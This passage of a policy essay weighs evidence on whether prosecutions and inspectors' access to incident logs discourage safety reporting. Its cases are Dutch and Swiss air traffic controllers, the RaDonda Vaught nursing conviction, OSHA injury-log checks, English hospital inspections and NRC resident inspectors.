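The thesis includes a chart of air safety reports from the airline whose accident led to the prosecution. Reports dipped in 2003, and Houtman wrote that the start of the judicial investigation could not explain the dip. Reports later rose, which the airline attributed to a campaign to encourage reporting. The airline accepted that the prosecution might have had an effect that the figures didn't show.

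Houtman doesn't name the airline, but the dates fit a case he describes at length. In January 2003 the tail of a Boeing 737 struck the runway at Rotterdam. Investigators found faults throughout the process of seating passengers and balancing the aircraft. A court acquitted the captain, but an appeal court convicted him in November 2008, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Houtman finished writing. Several pilots told him that the case had made them less inclined to report.

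If the chart shows this airline, the dip came in the year the case began, and the campaign could have hidden a longer decline. The chart is therefore weak evidence that prosecution did no harm, but it suggests that a prosecution need not cause a fall as visible as the one at LVNL.

Houtman cautiously suggested that controllers reacted more strongly than pilots because they work with many colleagues during a shift, so news of a case spreads quickly, while pilots spend a shift with the same colleague. The circumstances of the two prosecutions may also help explain the difference. The captain was prosecuted after an accident that he could hardly have concealed, while the controllers were prosecuted after a near miss, which people can often conceal. Controllers could therefore conclude that admitting a mistake put them at risk, while pilots could conclude that the risk came from having an accident.

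### The protections that Dutch controllers won

LVNL spent years arguing for a change in the law, and made progress only after it went to the press and members of parliament took an interest. CANSO dates legal protection for people who report from 2006, while LVNL says the arrangements have been in use since January 2007. The main ones are:

- The state does not prosecute unintentional violations that it learns of only through a compulsory report, except in cases of gross negligence.
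- Prosecutors can't use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, but they can use it against someone else.
- Prosecutors need a judge's permission to demand data from a company's internal safety investigation after a compulsory report.
- Prosecutors and the industry meet four times a year to discuss real cases and decide where gross negligence begins.

The protection is incomplete because someone who objects to a decision not to prosecute can complain to a court, which may order a prosecution. Also, when a controller reports a mistake shared with a colleague, the colleague has less protection than the controller who reported it.

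LVNL now informs prosecutors directly after a serious incident and sends them the conclusions of its investigation when they are ready. According to its *Publication of occurrence on 18 January 2020*, it has also published its serious incidents online since 2014, with a first account within five working days. LVNL's *Safety Communication* reports that prosecutors use this public register to check that LVNL follows up on incidents. They have become less inclined to intervene when an incident causes no injury or damage.

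LVNL reported in 2024 that prosecutors had brought no cases in commercial aviation for more than ten years. They still pursue private pilots. One accepted a €1,000 settlement after a near collision with a glider, according to the Public Prosecution Service. The service also says it gives people credit for reporting openly and may treat a failure to do so as a reason to act. In the reporter's inequality, this policy reduces the harm a reporter can expect from reporting and adds a penalty for staying silent.

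LVNL credits these arrangements with an "excellent reporting culture". It now analyses about 2,000 incident reports a year, but that figure covers incidents of all kinds, so we can't compare it with the earlier counts of 26 or 45.

The recovery in counts also came too early for the law to explain it. Reports of incidents caused by air traffic control were back at 45 in 2004, two years before the earliest date given for legal protection. Controllers may have become less afraid once the case was over, or LVNL's support for them may have helped. The protections may later have kept reporting high or raised it further, but LVNL has published no series that would show whether they did.

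The Dutch experience suggests that controllers can accept a prosecutor learning of serious incidents, as long as they trust him not to punish honest mistakes. But the evidence comes mainly from LVNL, which designed much of the system and promotes it abroad.

### The Swiss convictions

Swiss prosecutors brought three similar cases over incidents between 2011 and 2013. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) describes them from the controllers' side. Fabian Hummel was the defendant in the first case.

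| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| March 2011: two aircraft took off on crossing runways at Zurich, and one stopped | Acquittal in 2016, conviction in December 2018, conviction overturned in October 2019 |
| August 2012: near collision between an airliner and a light aircraft at Zurich | Acquittal in 2021 |
| April 2013: two airliners came too close south-east of Zurich | Conviction, upheld in June 2019 |

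Only one conviction survived, but prosecution can disrupt a controller's life for years even when it ends in acquittal, as it did for Hummel. His case lasted more than eight years. He lost his place in the tower two weeks after the incident and did not work there again for about ten years. The prosecutor used the accident investigators' report, which Swiss practice makes public, to press charges.

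After the June 2019 verdict, LVNL's safety manager warned that Swiss controllers might report less. In *Just Culture*, a personal opinion piece, Brüggen thought it fair to assume that they already reported less, or in less detail, than controllers elsewhere. Ten years before, Houtman had repeated a claim that prosecutions over two earlier incidents, at Geneva airport and in the mountains nearby, had reduced reporting in Switzerland. Neither Brüggen nor Houtman gave figures.

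By contrast, the number of incidents reported nationally has risen since 2019, according to the Swiss regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA). FOCA processed 9,995 reports in 2023 and 12,751 in 2024, according to its *Summary ASR 2024*. The figure for 2025 was 14,972, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Air traffic accidents increase by 20% in Switzerland*, whose headline confuses reports with accidents. The 2025 figure is 50% higher than the 2023 figure.

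FOCA cites a better reporting culture as one reason, along with more air traffic and more interference with GPS signals, both of which produce more events to report. Cases of GPS jamming rose by 55% in 2023 and by another 40% in 2024. FOCA has not published an estimate of how much each cause contributed.

The totals also include reports from commercial and private flying of every kind, on matters such as drunken passengers, bird strikes and damage by baggage vehicles, so a loss of candour among controllers would barely show. At its worst, the Dutch fall was 19 reports a year, equal to about 0.2% of the Swiss total for 2023.

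A count of controllers' own reports would be a much better test, but FOCA's summaries don't provide one. FOCA's *Annual Safety Report 2024* (2025) comes closest. Its chapter on air traffic management records 32% more runway incursions than in 2023 and 20% more near collisions in the air. But pilots report such events too, and the increases may reflect more incidents as well as more candour. The timing is also a problem, because the courts cleared two of the three controllers in 2019 and 2021, which may have reassured their colleagues just as the totals were rising.

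The Swiss totals make it unlikely that the convictions scared the country's aviation industry as a whole out of reporting incidents. But they don't show whether fewer controllers reported their own mistakes, since they are consistent with a large fall in that number or with none.

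## The RaDonda Vaught conviction and other prosecutions of hospital staff

Dutch air traffic controllers reported less after prosecutors charged three of their colleagues over an incident that hurt nobody. In the best-known American case, a Nashville jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, of criminally negligent homicide in March 2022 for giving 75-year-old Charlene Murphey the wrong drug. Nursing organisations predicted that hospital staff would start hiding their mistakes. It is still unclear whether they did. Two large hospital systems said a year later that staff were reporting more errors, but neither gave figures or isolated the verdict's effect.

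### A wrong drug and a prompt admission

Murphey was recovering from a brain bleed when she went for a scan on 26 December 2017. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. Vaught was covering wherever her unit needed help that day and also training a new nurse. She typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet to find Versed, not realising that the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. She then used the override, which unlocks a much wider range of drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

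Vaught didn't read the name on the vial. She gave the injection in the radiology department and left. Murphey lay unmonitored for perhaps half an hour before a porter found her unresponsive, and she died early the next morning.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the federal inspection record, reports that a second nurse noticed what was in the used vial and asked Vaught whether she had given it to Murphey. Vaught went straight to the doctors, told them it was her mistake, and filed a report in the hospital's incident log at about four o'clock. Supporters often describe her as a nurse who turned herself in. She was candid at once, but she could hardly have hidden the error for long, because a colleague already had the vial.

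### The route from the hospital to the prosecutors

People who oppose regulator access fear that a regulator will learn of an employee's mistake and tell the police. That happened in the Vaught case, although the regulator learned of the mistake from an anonymous tip, not from the incident log.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2017 | Vaught tells the doctors and files an incident report |
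| 27 December 2017 | Murphey dies, and her death certificate gives a natural cause |
| 3 January 2018 | The hospital dismisses Vaught |
| 3 October 2018 | An anonymous tip reaches state and federal health officials |
| 23 October 2018 | The state health department closes a complaint against Vaught without action |
| 31 October to 8 November 2018 | Inspectors visit the hospital unannounced and interview staff |
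| November 2018 | State detectives open a criminal investigation |
| December 2018 | The health department reopens its case against Vaught |
| 1 February 2019 | A grand jury indicts her |
| July 2021 | The nursing board revokes her licence |
| 25 March 2022 | A jury convicts her |

A timeline by the American Association of Colleges of Nursing gives the date of the tip. The health department's two decisions appear in the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025). The court put the start of the criminal investigation in December, but the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, which conducted it, gave November in *Middle Tennessee Nurse Charged with Patient Abuse, Reckless Homicide* (2019).

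For more than nine months, the hospital did not report the death to state or federal health regulators, although the law required it to. Its risk managers told inspectors they followed state rules from 2009, which they read as covering matters such as abuse, fires and strikes. The hospital's regulatory officer thought it should have reported the death. This looks like the confusion over reporting rules that HHS OIG found at other hospitals. But confusion may not be the whole explanation, because Vanderbilt had also reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing her death publicly.

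The tip led to the inspection, and the state health department alerted the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI). It isn't clear whether the department passed on only the tip or also the inspectors' findings, since the inspection and the alert happened within the same few weeks.

The department handled complaints against nurses and, according to the hospital's statement in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018), notified Vanderbilt of the inspection's adverse finding. In October 2018 it wrote to Vaught that her case did not merit further action, but in January 2019, shortly before the indictment, its officials met detectives and the district attorney's office to discuss the case. A nurse who reads about this has good reason to doubt a regulator's assurance that it won't act on her mistake.

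The TBI may also have obtained the incident report Vaught filed at the time. She said it did in an interview with the World Socialist Web Site (2024), but that is her own recollection, published by a partisan outlet. Even if she is right, the prosecution had stronger evidence. According to NewsChannel 5's *I probably just killed a patient*, jurors heard a recorded interview in which she told a TBI agent that her mistake had essentially caused the patient's death.

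The case therefore only partly supports the critics of access. It shows that information can pass quickly from a health regulator to the police, which is a strong argument for limits on how such information can be used. But keeping the regulator away from the log did not protect Vaught. The hospital read her report and dismissed her eight days after the error. An inspector with standing access could have read the report in December 2017, but it is unknown whether the inspector would have called the police.

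### Why prosecutors thought this was more than a mistake

The district attorney, Glenn Funk, argued that Vaught had ignored a series of warnings. He listed 18 moments that he said amounted to gross neglect, according to Axios' *Debate over RaDonda Vaught case hits DA race* (2022), though his spokesman counted 17. The vial's red cap carried a warning that it held a paralysing agent. Vecuronium comes as a powder that the nurse must mix with liquid, whereas Versed is already a liquid. Vaught also left without checking how Murphey reacted. In a statement reported by KRDO, Funk's office said this was not a "singular" or "momentary" mistake.

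Funk said the nurses and other experts his office consulted agreed that it should prosecute. The jury included a longtime nurse and another health professional, and it reached its verdict in less than four hours, according to KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict*. Some nurses agreed with the verdict. Scott Shelp, a California nurse, said no competent nurse would have made the same error.

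The defence blamed the hospital's systems. Vaught had told the nursing board that staff used overrides every day, partly because a software upgrade was causing long delays at the cabinets. A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution confirmed the delays. A TBI agent testified that the health department believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but no authority penalised the hospital.

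The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Roughly, recklessness means ignoring a known risk, while criminal negligence means failing to see a risk that a reasonably careful person would have seen. In May 2022 the judge gave Vaught three years' probation and agreed to expunge the conviction if she completed probation. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* noted that prosecutors had not opposed probation.

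Just culture would not automatically have protected Vaught, because it allows punishment for gross negligence, so someone can support just culture and still think Funk was right to prosecute. But a nurse who thinks Vaught made an honest mistake will conclude that honest mistakes can lead to prison, and that belief would affect the nurse's willingness to report.

### How much should one conviction change a nurse's decision?

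Carolyn Barber, an emergency doctor, described such prosecutions as extremely rare. Her commentary, *Why a nurse's recent homicide conviction could make America's hospitals even less safe* (Barber, 2022), put the number of working registered nurses in the United States at about three million. If prosecutors charged ten of them a year over medical errors, a typical nurse's chance of being charged would be one in 300,000 each year. If she valued avoiding prosecution at $5 million, the expected cost would be about $17 a year, which is trivial compared with the $1,500 that the nurse in the earlier example expected to gain from a single report.

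The calculation is very different for a nurse whose error has just killed someone. If her chance of prosecution is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $5,000, and a report might well increase that chance. On these invented but generous numbers, the threat of prosecution should mainly discourage reports of fatal errors and have little effect on reports of near misses, where there is no victim.

Nurses told Barber they expected the opposite, that colleagues would become much less likely to report even near misses. They may overestimate the risk of prosecution, as people tend to do with dangers they hear about constantly. TikTok videos tagged with Vaught's name drew more than 47 million views within weeks of the verdict. But nurses may also have been reacting to Vaught being fired and losing her licence, which are much more common punishments than prison.

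### What nursing bodies and experts predicted

There are many predictions about the verdict's effect, but they are the weakest evidence of it. Three days after the verdict, Begley (2022) wrote for the American Hospital Association, in *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, that the verdict would have a "chilling effect on the culture of safety". In *AACN's Statement on the Conviction of RaDonda Vaught* (2022), the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses predicted that it would harm timely and honest reporting. Bruce Lambert, a patient safety expert at Northwestern University, told Insurance Journal (2022) that nurses and doctors would stop reporting medication errors.

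These people know hospitals well, and they broadly agreed. But they were mostly applying the same general principle, that punishment leads people to hide errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Many also spoke for nurses or hospitals, who have their own reasons to oppose criminal charges.

Some of the claims were also made before there could be any evidence for them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement said on 30 March, five days after the verdict, that the case had "already damaged patient safety", according to *Nurse Conviction for Medical Error Roils Patient Safety, Nursing Groups* (2022). Linda Aiken, a nursing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the example of a nurse admitting she had almost given the wrong drug, and said "nobody is going to say that now". Taken literally, that was wrong, because at least one large hospital system was still rewarding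 staff for such reports a year later.

Prosecutors had no better evidence when they told Insurance Journal that the verdict would not set a precedent for further criminal cases over medical errors. Barber notes that a month after the verdict, a North Carolina grand jury indicted a jail's on-call nurse over an inmate's death in 2019. The Tennessee verdict may have had nothing to do with that indictment, but nurses who heard about both cases could reasonably have thought that prosecutions were becoming more common.

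### What nurses said they would do

Surveys and interviews are better evidence than predictions because the respondents are the people who decide whether to report. But those carried out after the verdict were either small or about a different question.

| Who answered | When | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses in Washington State | Around 2011 | Errors and punishment | About half felt an error would count against them, and nearly a third hesitated to report |
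| 191,977 staff at 320 American hospitals | Results published in 2021 | Errors and punishment | More than 45% felt that staff's mistakes counted against them |
| Nurses on Twitter, number not given | Spring 2022 | The verdict | 86% disagreed with it |
| 277 nurse practitioners and nurse anaesthetists | After the trial | Preventing medication errors | 43% chose better dispensing systems, and 33% chose a culture of trust and safety for reporting |
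| Eight nurses at one hospital | May to July 2022 | The case and error reporting | All thought the publicity might affect timely reporting |

Respondents to the Twitter poll by the journal American Nurse were self-selected. The journal also asked only about the verdict, and a nurse can object strongly to the verdict and still report her errors. Doximity, an online network for clinicians, didn't explain how it chose the 277 advanced-practice nurses it polled. It asked them how to prevent errors, not whether they would report one.

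The eight interviews in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) are more informative. The nurses worked in seven specialties at a teaching hospital and had at least nine years' experience. They were recruited through posters and suggestions from other participants. They thought others might now delay reporting an error, play it down or blame someone else. One expected nurses to become reluctant to report even minor errors.

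Much of their anger was at the hospital, not the prosecutor. They said that Vaught had followed the reporting procedure and that her employer had abandoned her. Some had themselves been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. This fits the view that people's willingness to report depends more on what happens after a report than on who reads it.

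Eight volunteers from one hospital can't show how common these attitudes are. Recruitment began two days after the sentencing, when feelings were probably at their strongest, and nurses who were upset about the case may have been more likely to volunteer. Dekeseredy and colleagues called their study one of the few to "quantify" the concern about reporting, but the interviews only explain why nurses might keep quiet.

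Some of Barber's interviewees were blunter, including Leslie Silket, a nurse in California, who said, "We will not report errors for fear of going to jail." We don't know whether she or her colleagues then withheld any reports. In the earlier survey of doctors at teaching hospitals, what doctors said they would report poorly matched what they had reported.

Fear of punishment was widespread in hospitals before a jury convicted Vaught. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) reports that in the large federal survey, 49% of respondents felt that when someone reported an event, their hospital wrote up the person and not the problem. More than 59% thought that staff worried about mistakes staying in their personnel files. These results had improved slightly since 2011. The answers all predate the verdict. The article says they also predate the prosecution, but prosecutors charged Vaught in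 February 2019, so some of the later answers may reflect her arrest.

It is therefore easy to overestimate how much the verdict affected what nurses said afterwards. If 45% of hospital staff had said in a June 2022 survey that mistakes counted against them, many commentators would have blamed the trial, even though the figure would have been the same as before. A useful survey would ask similar staff the same question before and after March 2022, and preferably also ask whether they had recently left an error unreported.

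### What happened to the number of reports

Counts of reports are the most direct evidence, if other causes of change can be ruled out. For *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, Becker's Hospital Review spoke to leaders at four hospital systems. Leaders at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey and the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio said that staff were reporting more errors than before.

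Both gave explanations unrelated to the verdict. Hackensack Meridian said its staff had more time to complete reports as the number of COVID-19 patients fell. It had also connected its patient records to its reporting software, so clinicians no longer had to switch between the two, and had introduced a "Good Catch" programme that recognises one employee each month for reporting a problem before it causes serious harm. The Cleveland Clinic credited its safety strategy and its just culture policy.

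Improvements like these could easily hide a chilling effect. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 reports a month. Better software and quieter wards would raise that by 30%, but fear after the verdict cuts the higher total by 15%. The hospital then receives 1,000 × 1.30 × 0.85 = 1,105 reports. Managers see a rise of about 10%, although staff are withholding 15% of the reports they would otherwise have filed.

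The Cleveland Clinic's account also starts too late to show whether reporting fell right after the verdict. The clinic described a steady increase over the previous nine months, which began around June 2022. The verdict came in March, so reporting could have dropped sharply in the spring and then recovered. Hospitals that are proud of their safety work are also more likely to discuss it with a journalist, and neither system is in Tennessee, where the reaction might have been strongest.

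The two accounts make it unlikely that nurses everywhere stopped admitting errors, because the improvements at these two systems would then have had to make up for an enormous loss. A moderate fall in reporting, or a fall limited to the most serious errors, remains quite possible.

A drop in the number of reports would also be hard to interpret, because the verdict may have changed how nurses work. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that she would no longer use the cabinet override for anything beyond basic saline. Some nurses interviewed by Dekeseredy and colleagues had become more cautious about overrides or would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors. These habits could delay treatment, but they could also prevent some drug errors, leaving fewer to report. Events and the capture rate could therefore fall at the same time.

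Researchers could use records from drug cabinets to separate the two. The cabinets automatically record withdrawals, including Vaught's at 2:59 p.m. Researchers could identify drugs that nurses withdrew without a matching order, use patients' charts to exclude genuine emergencies, and see how many of the remaining errors appeared in the incident log before and after the verdict. Near misses would be especially useful, since a nurse who notices the wrong drug before giving it can usually put it back without telling anyone. Comparing hospitals in Tennessee with similar ones elsewhere would show whether the reaction was local, though publicity about the trial reached nurses everywhere.

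HHS OIG could also repeat its chart review. The latest review covered patients who left hospital in October 2018, before the charges, so it could be a rough baseline.

### Kentucky's immunity law

Organisers of a protest outside Vaught's sentencing hearing told KFF Health News that they had spoken to Tennessee lawmakers about protecting nurses from prosecution for medical errors and would seek similar bills in every state. In March 2024 Kentucky became the first state to pass such a law, according to Dekeseredy and colleagues. The law, House Bill 159, gives healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for harm caused by an act or omission in their work, except for conduct such as wilful or malicious acts.

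Whether a law like this would have protected Vaught depends on how its exceptions treat gross negligence. Nobody claimed that she meant to harm Murphey, but the jury convicted her of gross neglect. If an exception covers gross negligence, a prosecutor could still bring a case like hers by arguing that the nurse's carelessness was extreme.

Dekeseredy and colleagues present Kentucky's law as a response to nurses' fears and don't report any measured effect on error reporting. If nurses keep quiet mainly because they fear prosecution, reporting in Kentucky should rise relative to neighbouring states, especially for serious drug errors. If they mainly fear their employers, it should barely change, because immunity from prosecution doesn't stop a hospital from dismissing a nurse or a board from revoking her licence. Vaught lost her job within eight days and her licence before the trial began.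 The nursing board also fined her $3,000, and the appeal court upheld the revocation in March 2025.

Kentucky's immunity, as Dekeseredy and colleagues describe it, also differs from the protections that aviation regulators offer. Danish controllers and American pilots have to file a report to gain protection, while a Kentucky nurse has the same immunity whether she reports her error or hides it. The law makes it less dangerous for her to admit the error but gives her no new reason to do so.

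## What happened when inspectors read the log and acted on it

In the Vaught case, the regulator acted on an anonymous tip, not on the hospital's incident log. American factories provide a more direct test. From late 1981, federal safety inspectors arriving at a factory first calculated its injury rate from its injury log, then used that rate to decide whether to continue the inspection.

### How a low injury count sent inspectors away

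A law of 1970 requires American employers to record work-related illnesses, and injuries that need more than first aid. GAO's *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used these records. OSHA ranked manufacturing industries by their injury rates, which came from a confidential survey of employers, and started with factories in the industries with the highest rates. On arrival, the inspector worked out the factory's own rate from its log:

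injury rate = 100 × lost-time injuries in a year ÷ full-time workers

A lost-time injury is one that keeps a worker at home or on restricted duties. If the factory's rate of these injuries was below the average for all manufacturing, the inspector left without looking at the factory floor. About half of OSHA's targeted safety inspections ended this way in fiscal year 1984.

This gave some factories a strong reason to leave injuries out. The average injury rate was 4.2 when GAO did its audit. A factory with 200 workers and nine lost-time injuries had a rate of 4.5 and got a full inspection. By omitting one injury, it could lower its rate to 4.0 and avoid that inspection. The risk of punishment was small. In 1984 and 1985 together, OSHA cited only eight employers nationwide for significant record-keeping violations, and the largest initial penalty was $5,000.

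The temptation to hide injuries varied between factories. A factory with a rate of 12 would have had to hide about two-thirds of its injuries to get below the average, while one with a rate of 2 had no reason to hide any. We would therefore expect a modest fall in the average reported rate, mostly from factories a little above the cut-off.

### Ruser and Smith's comparison

Some states ran their own inspection programmes and had declined to adopt the records check, and OSHA did not use it in low-hazard industries. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, used the exempt factories as a comparison group. They used injury rates that factories had reported to the government's survey between 1979 and 1985 to test whether rates changed differently after 1981 at high-hazard factories subject to the check than at similar factories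 in states without it and at low-hazard factories.

The data covered 3,059 factories that inspectors had not visited. In four statistical models that allowed for other differences, reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14% at factories potentially subject to the check. GAO put the effect at up to 7%, perhaps because its auditors had seen an earlier version of the paper.

This is the best-designed study of the question. It had a comparison group, so a recession or a national change in working methods can't easily explain the result. Publicity can't explain it either, because the government did not disclose individual employers' survey answers. Inspectors had not ordered these factories to fix anything. Managers seem to have been preparing for an inspection that might never happen. In fiscal year 1987, OSHA made about 7,500 targeted safety inspections among some 78,000 high-hazard factories,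 so a factory had roughly a one in ten chance of a visit that year.

The main alternative explanation is that the factories became safer. Ruser and Smith accepted that the check might have led managers to pay more attention to safety, which would have reduced injuries as well as reports of them. Their later paper makes this less likely. *Reestimating Osha's Effects* (1991) found no evidence that OSHA inspections, or the threat of them, reduced injury rates. If full inspections didn't make factories safer, it would be surprising if a check of the log did. But managers could earn an exemption by preventing injuries as well as by hiding them, so some of the fall in reported injuries may have been real.

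The 1991 paper again found that reported injury rates were biased downwards at uninspected factories where the records check applied, but it found no such bias at factories that inspectors had visited. Managers who had met an inspector may have taken the log more seriously, or seen less point in leaving injuries out. Alternatively, the visits may not have made reporting any more candid. A factory that under-reported successfully would have received only a brief records check, so the factories that went through a full inspection would mostly be those that had recorded their injuries honestly.

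### What inspectors found when they rebuilt the logs

Ruser and Smith inferred missing injuries by comparing rates, but inspectors later looked for them directly. In 1987 they visited about 200 factories in Massachusetts and Missouri and reconstructed each log from medical records, other company records and employee interviews. They then compared each reconstructed log with the one the employer had kept.

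According to GAO, 36% of the employers had left out some injuries, and 23% had left out lost-time injuries. Overall, about a quarter of lost-time injuries were missing from the logs. At 9% of the factories, the omissions were deliberate, substantially lowered the injury rate, or pushed it below the national average. In a separate programme at 40 chemical plants, inspectors found significant omissions at more than half, and OSHA cited eight employers for deliberate violations. Neither sample represents the whole country.

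Much of this was due to confusion. The record-keeping guidelines ran to 83 pages, and employers in the two states also listed many injuries they didn't need to. But almost none of these unnecessary entries involved lost time, so they did not raise the rate that OSHA used. That fits with some managers watching the rate, though the rules are also hardest to apply to minor injuries.

The two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of how much under-recording the records check caused. Suppose 100 lost-time injuries occur and the log holds 75 of them. If the check reduced recording by 5% to 14%, the log would have held 79 to 87 without it, so the check would account for 4 to 12 of the 25 missing injuries, or roughly a sixth to a half. The share in 1987 was probably towards the lower end, since OSHA had already begun to weaken the check. GAO's other explanations included careless record-keeping,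 safety contests between worksites and employers' wish to dispute compensation claims.

Inspectors who trusted a low injury rate missed many problems. From January 1986, OSHA required a full inspection at every tenth factory on its list, whatever the log showed. GAO reviewed all 148 of these inspections at eight OSHA offices and found that 26 of the factories had no log.

| Injury rate in the log | Factories | With a serious violation | With five or more | Average number of serious violations |
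|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 or higher | 72 | 76% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Below 4.2 | 50 | 60% | 16% | 2.1 |

The log was somewhat informative, because factories with low rates had fewer violations. But under the old procedure, inspectors would have walked away from 30 factories with serious safety violations.

### Was it the reading or the reward?

OSHA's check combined an inspector reading the log with a reward for a low count, two things that people often treat as one. Because they came together, Ruser and Smith's comparison can't separate their effects statistically, but the reward is a much better explanation for the result than the inspector's access to the log.

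Employers who left injuries out of the log ran little risk from an inspector who only read it. In fiscal year 1987, OSHA found record-keeping violations in only 8% of its inspections, and GAO found that the great majority of these involved employers who kept no log. Inspectors found violations at half or more of the factories only in the two programmes where they compared the log with other records. Before 1986, an employer who trimmed the log could therefore expect a brief visit and no penalty, while one who kept an honest log might face a full inspection because of how OSHA used the injury figures from the log.

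Of the 22 state and territorial programmes that GAO surveyed, 13 had chosen not to adopt the original check. Officials from four of them said that it encouraged under-reporting, and officials from five thought it was a poor use of resources.

The case is also about employers, who kept the log and benefited from a low injury rate. It doesn't show that injured workers kept quiet. GAO looked at 14 inspections that had led to significant record-keeping fines, and in six of them OSHA had learned of the problem from complaints by unions or employees.

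OSHA tried to remove the reward for leaving injuries out of the log and to penalize omissions. From April 1986, its inspectors had to check the log against other records and talk to employees about it. The agency also began fining the worst offenders for each missing entry, and in the 21 months to September 1987 it proposed more than $10 million in penalties against 65 employers. One of them, a meat-packer fined $690,000, had twice received a records check instead of a full inspection. From March 1988, inspectors had to walk through the hazardous areas of every factory they visited, even if its injury rate was low.

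Factories still had some incentive to hide injuries, although GAO concluded that it had gone. A factory with an above-average injury rate automatically got a full inspection, whereas one with a low rate got it only if the inspector found something worrying during the walk-through or in the records. GAO also finished its audit too soon to measure whether the new rules made the logs more complete.

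Safety+Health's *Recordkeeping results* describes a later OSHA programme that collected injury data from about 80,000 workplaces in high-hazard industries and used each workplace's figures to choose about 4,100 for inspection. A low figure could presumably keep inspectors away again. OSHA audited the records of only about 250 of roughly 130,000 workplaces a year, or about one in 500, according to Reliable Plant's summary of a later federal audit. Inspectors arrived about two years after the events, and OSHA did not always require them to interview workers.

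### Hospital inspections in England

Researchers have studied hospital inspections with similar care, but mostly to find out whether they make patients safer. The strongest study, *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019), followed 150 trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Between September 2013 and September 2014, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspected 66 of them under a demanding new system, with larger teams and longer visits, and 46 under its older, lighter one. The other 38 had no inspection in that period.

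From April 2012 to June 2016, the researchers tracked pressure ulcers (bedsores) and falls that harmed patients, using a national census in which trained staff counted these harms on one day each month. The census is separate from the incident log, so the study doesn't directly show whether staff filed fewer incident reports. But recorded harm fell more slowly after an inspection, whereas we might expect it to fall faster if inspections made hospital staff hide harm in general.

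| Monthly change per 10,000 patients | Pressure ulcers, before | Pressure ulcers, after | Harmful falls, before | Harmful falls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inspections | −4.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Older inspections | −7.0 | −0.5 | −8.0 | −0.5 |
| No inspection | −7.7 | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |

For the uninspected trusts, the researchers used November 2013, the busiest month for inspections, as the dividing line.

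Castro-Avila and colleagues suggested that staff might have become more willing to report after an inspection, which would make progress look slower than it was. They cited earlier research finding that routine reporting systems captured only about 56% of falls and 23% of pressure ulcers, so reporting had plenty of room to increase. But progress also slowed at uninspected trusts, so something other than the inspections probably caused the slowdown. When the researchers compared a subset of similar trusts, they found no significant changes.

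One result might reflect concealment. CQC announced its visits 16 to 20 weeks in advance. At trusts facing the older type of inspection, recorded pressure ulcers fell by about 47 per 10,000 patients after the announcement, compared with a rate of about 600 at the start of the study. Staff may have prevented ulcers by turning patients in bed more often, or they may have recorded fewer of the ulcers they found. But the drop could well be chance, because there was no clear drop at trusts awaiting the tougher inspections, where the pressure to look good should have been greater.

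The incentives also differed from OSHA's. CQC did not use these two measures to choose which trusts to inspect, so recording little harm did not help a trust avoid inspection. CQC's website also carried a score for potential under-reporting of safety incidents at each trust, and CQC later rated trusts' reporting culture, so a suspiciously short log could count against a trust. The study is good evidence that inspections of this kind did not cause a collapse in recorded harm, but it provides little evidence about whether nurses left awkward details out of incident reports.

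A second study, described by The King's Fund, a British health think tank, looked at CQC's inspections and ratings in four sectors between 2015 and 2018. The measurable effects were again small and mixed. This study, too, was about how well hospitals and other providers performed.

American hospitals have faced a more direct penalty for what they record. They lose money if they have a high rate of severe pressure ulcers, which gives them a reason to under-report. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* (Averill, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) examined a 23.5% fall in hospital-acquired pressure ulcers over four years, which federal agencies had announced. The researchers suspected that the penalty had contributed to the fall, yet they found that the number of severe ulcers in hospitals' billing claims had not changed. If hospitals had been removing severe ulcers from their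 claims, that number should have fallen, unless the true number was rising. The paper gives good reason to doubt the announced improvement, but it is weak evidence that the penalty caused under-reporting. Some of the researchers worked for 3M Health Information Systems, which has a commercial interest in how hospitals measure such harms.

### Nuclear plants, where inspectors read every entry

American nuclear power plants provide the clearest example of embedded inspectors with access to the whole log. According to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), the government began stationing inspectors at plants in a 1974 pilot programme and formally adopted the practice in 1977. By 2014 every operating plant had at least two full-time resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

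The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), an inspection manual chapter that took effect in July, says resident inspectors should screen every item that staff enter in the plant's system for recording and fixing problems. Inspectors can read the entries or attend the daily meeting where managers review them. They also tour the plant, watch the control room and check whether the problems they notice are already in the log.

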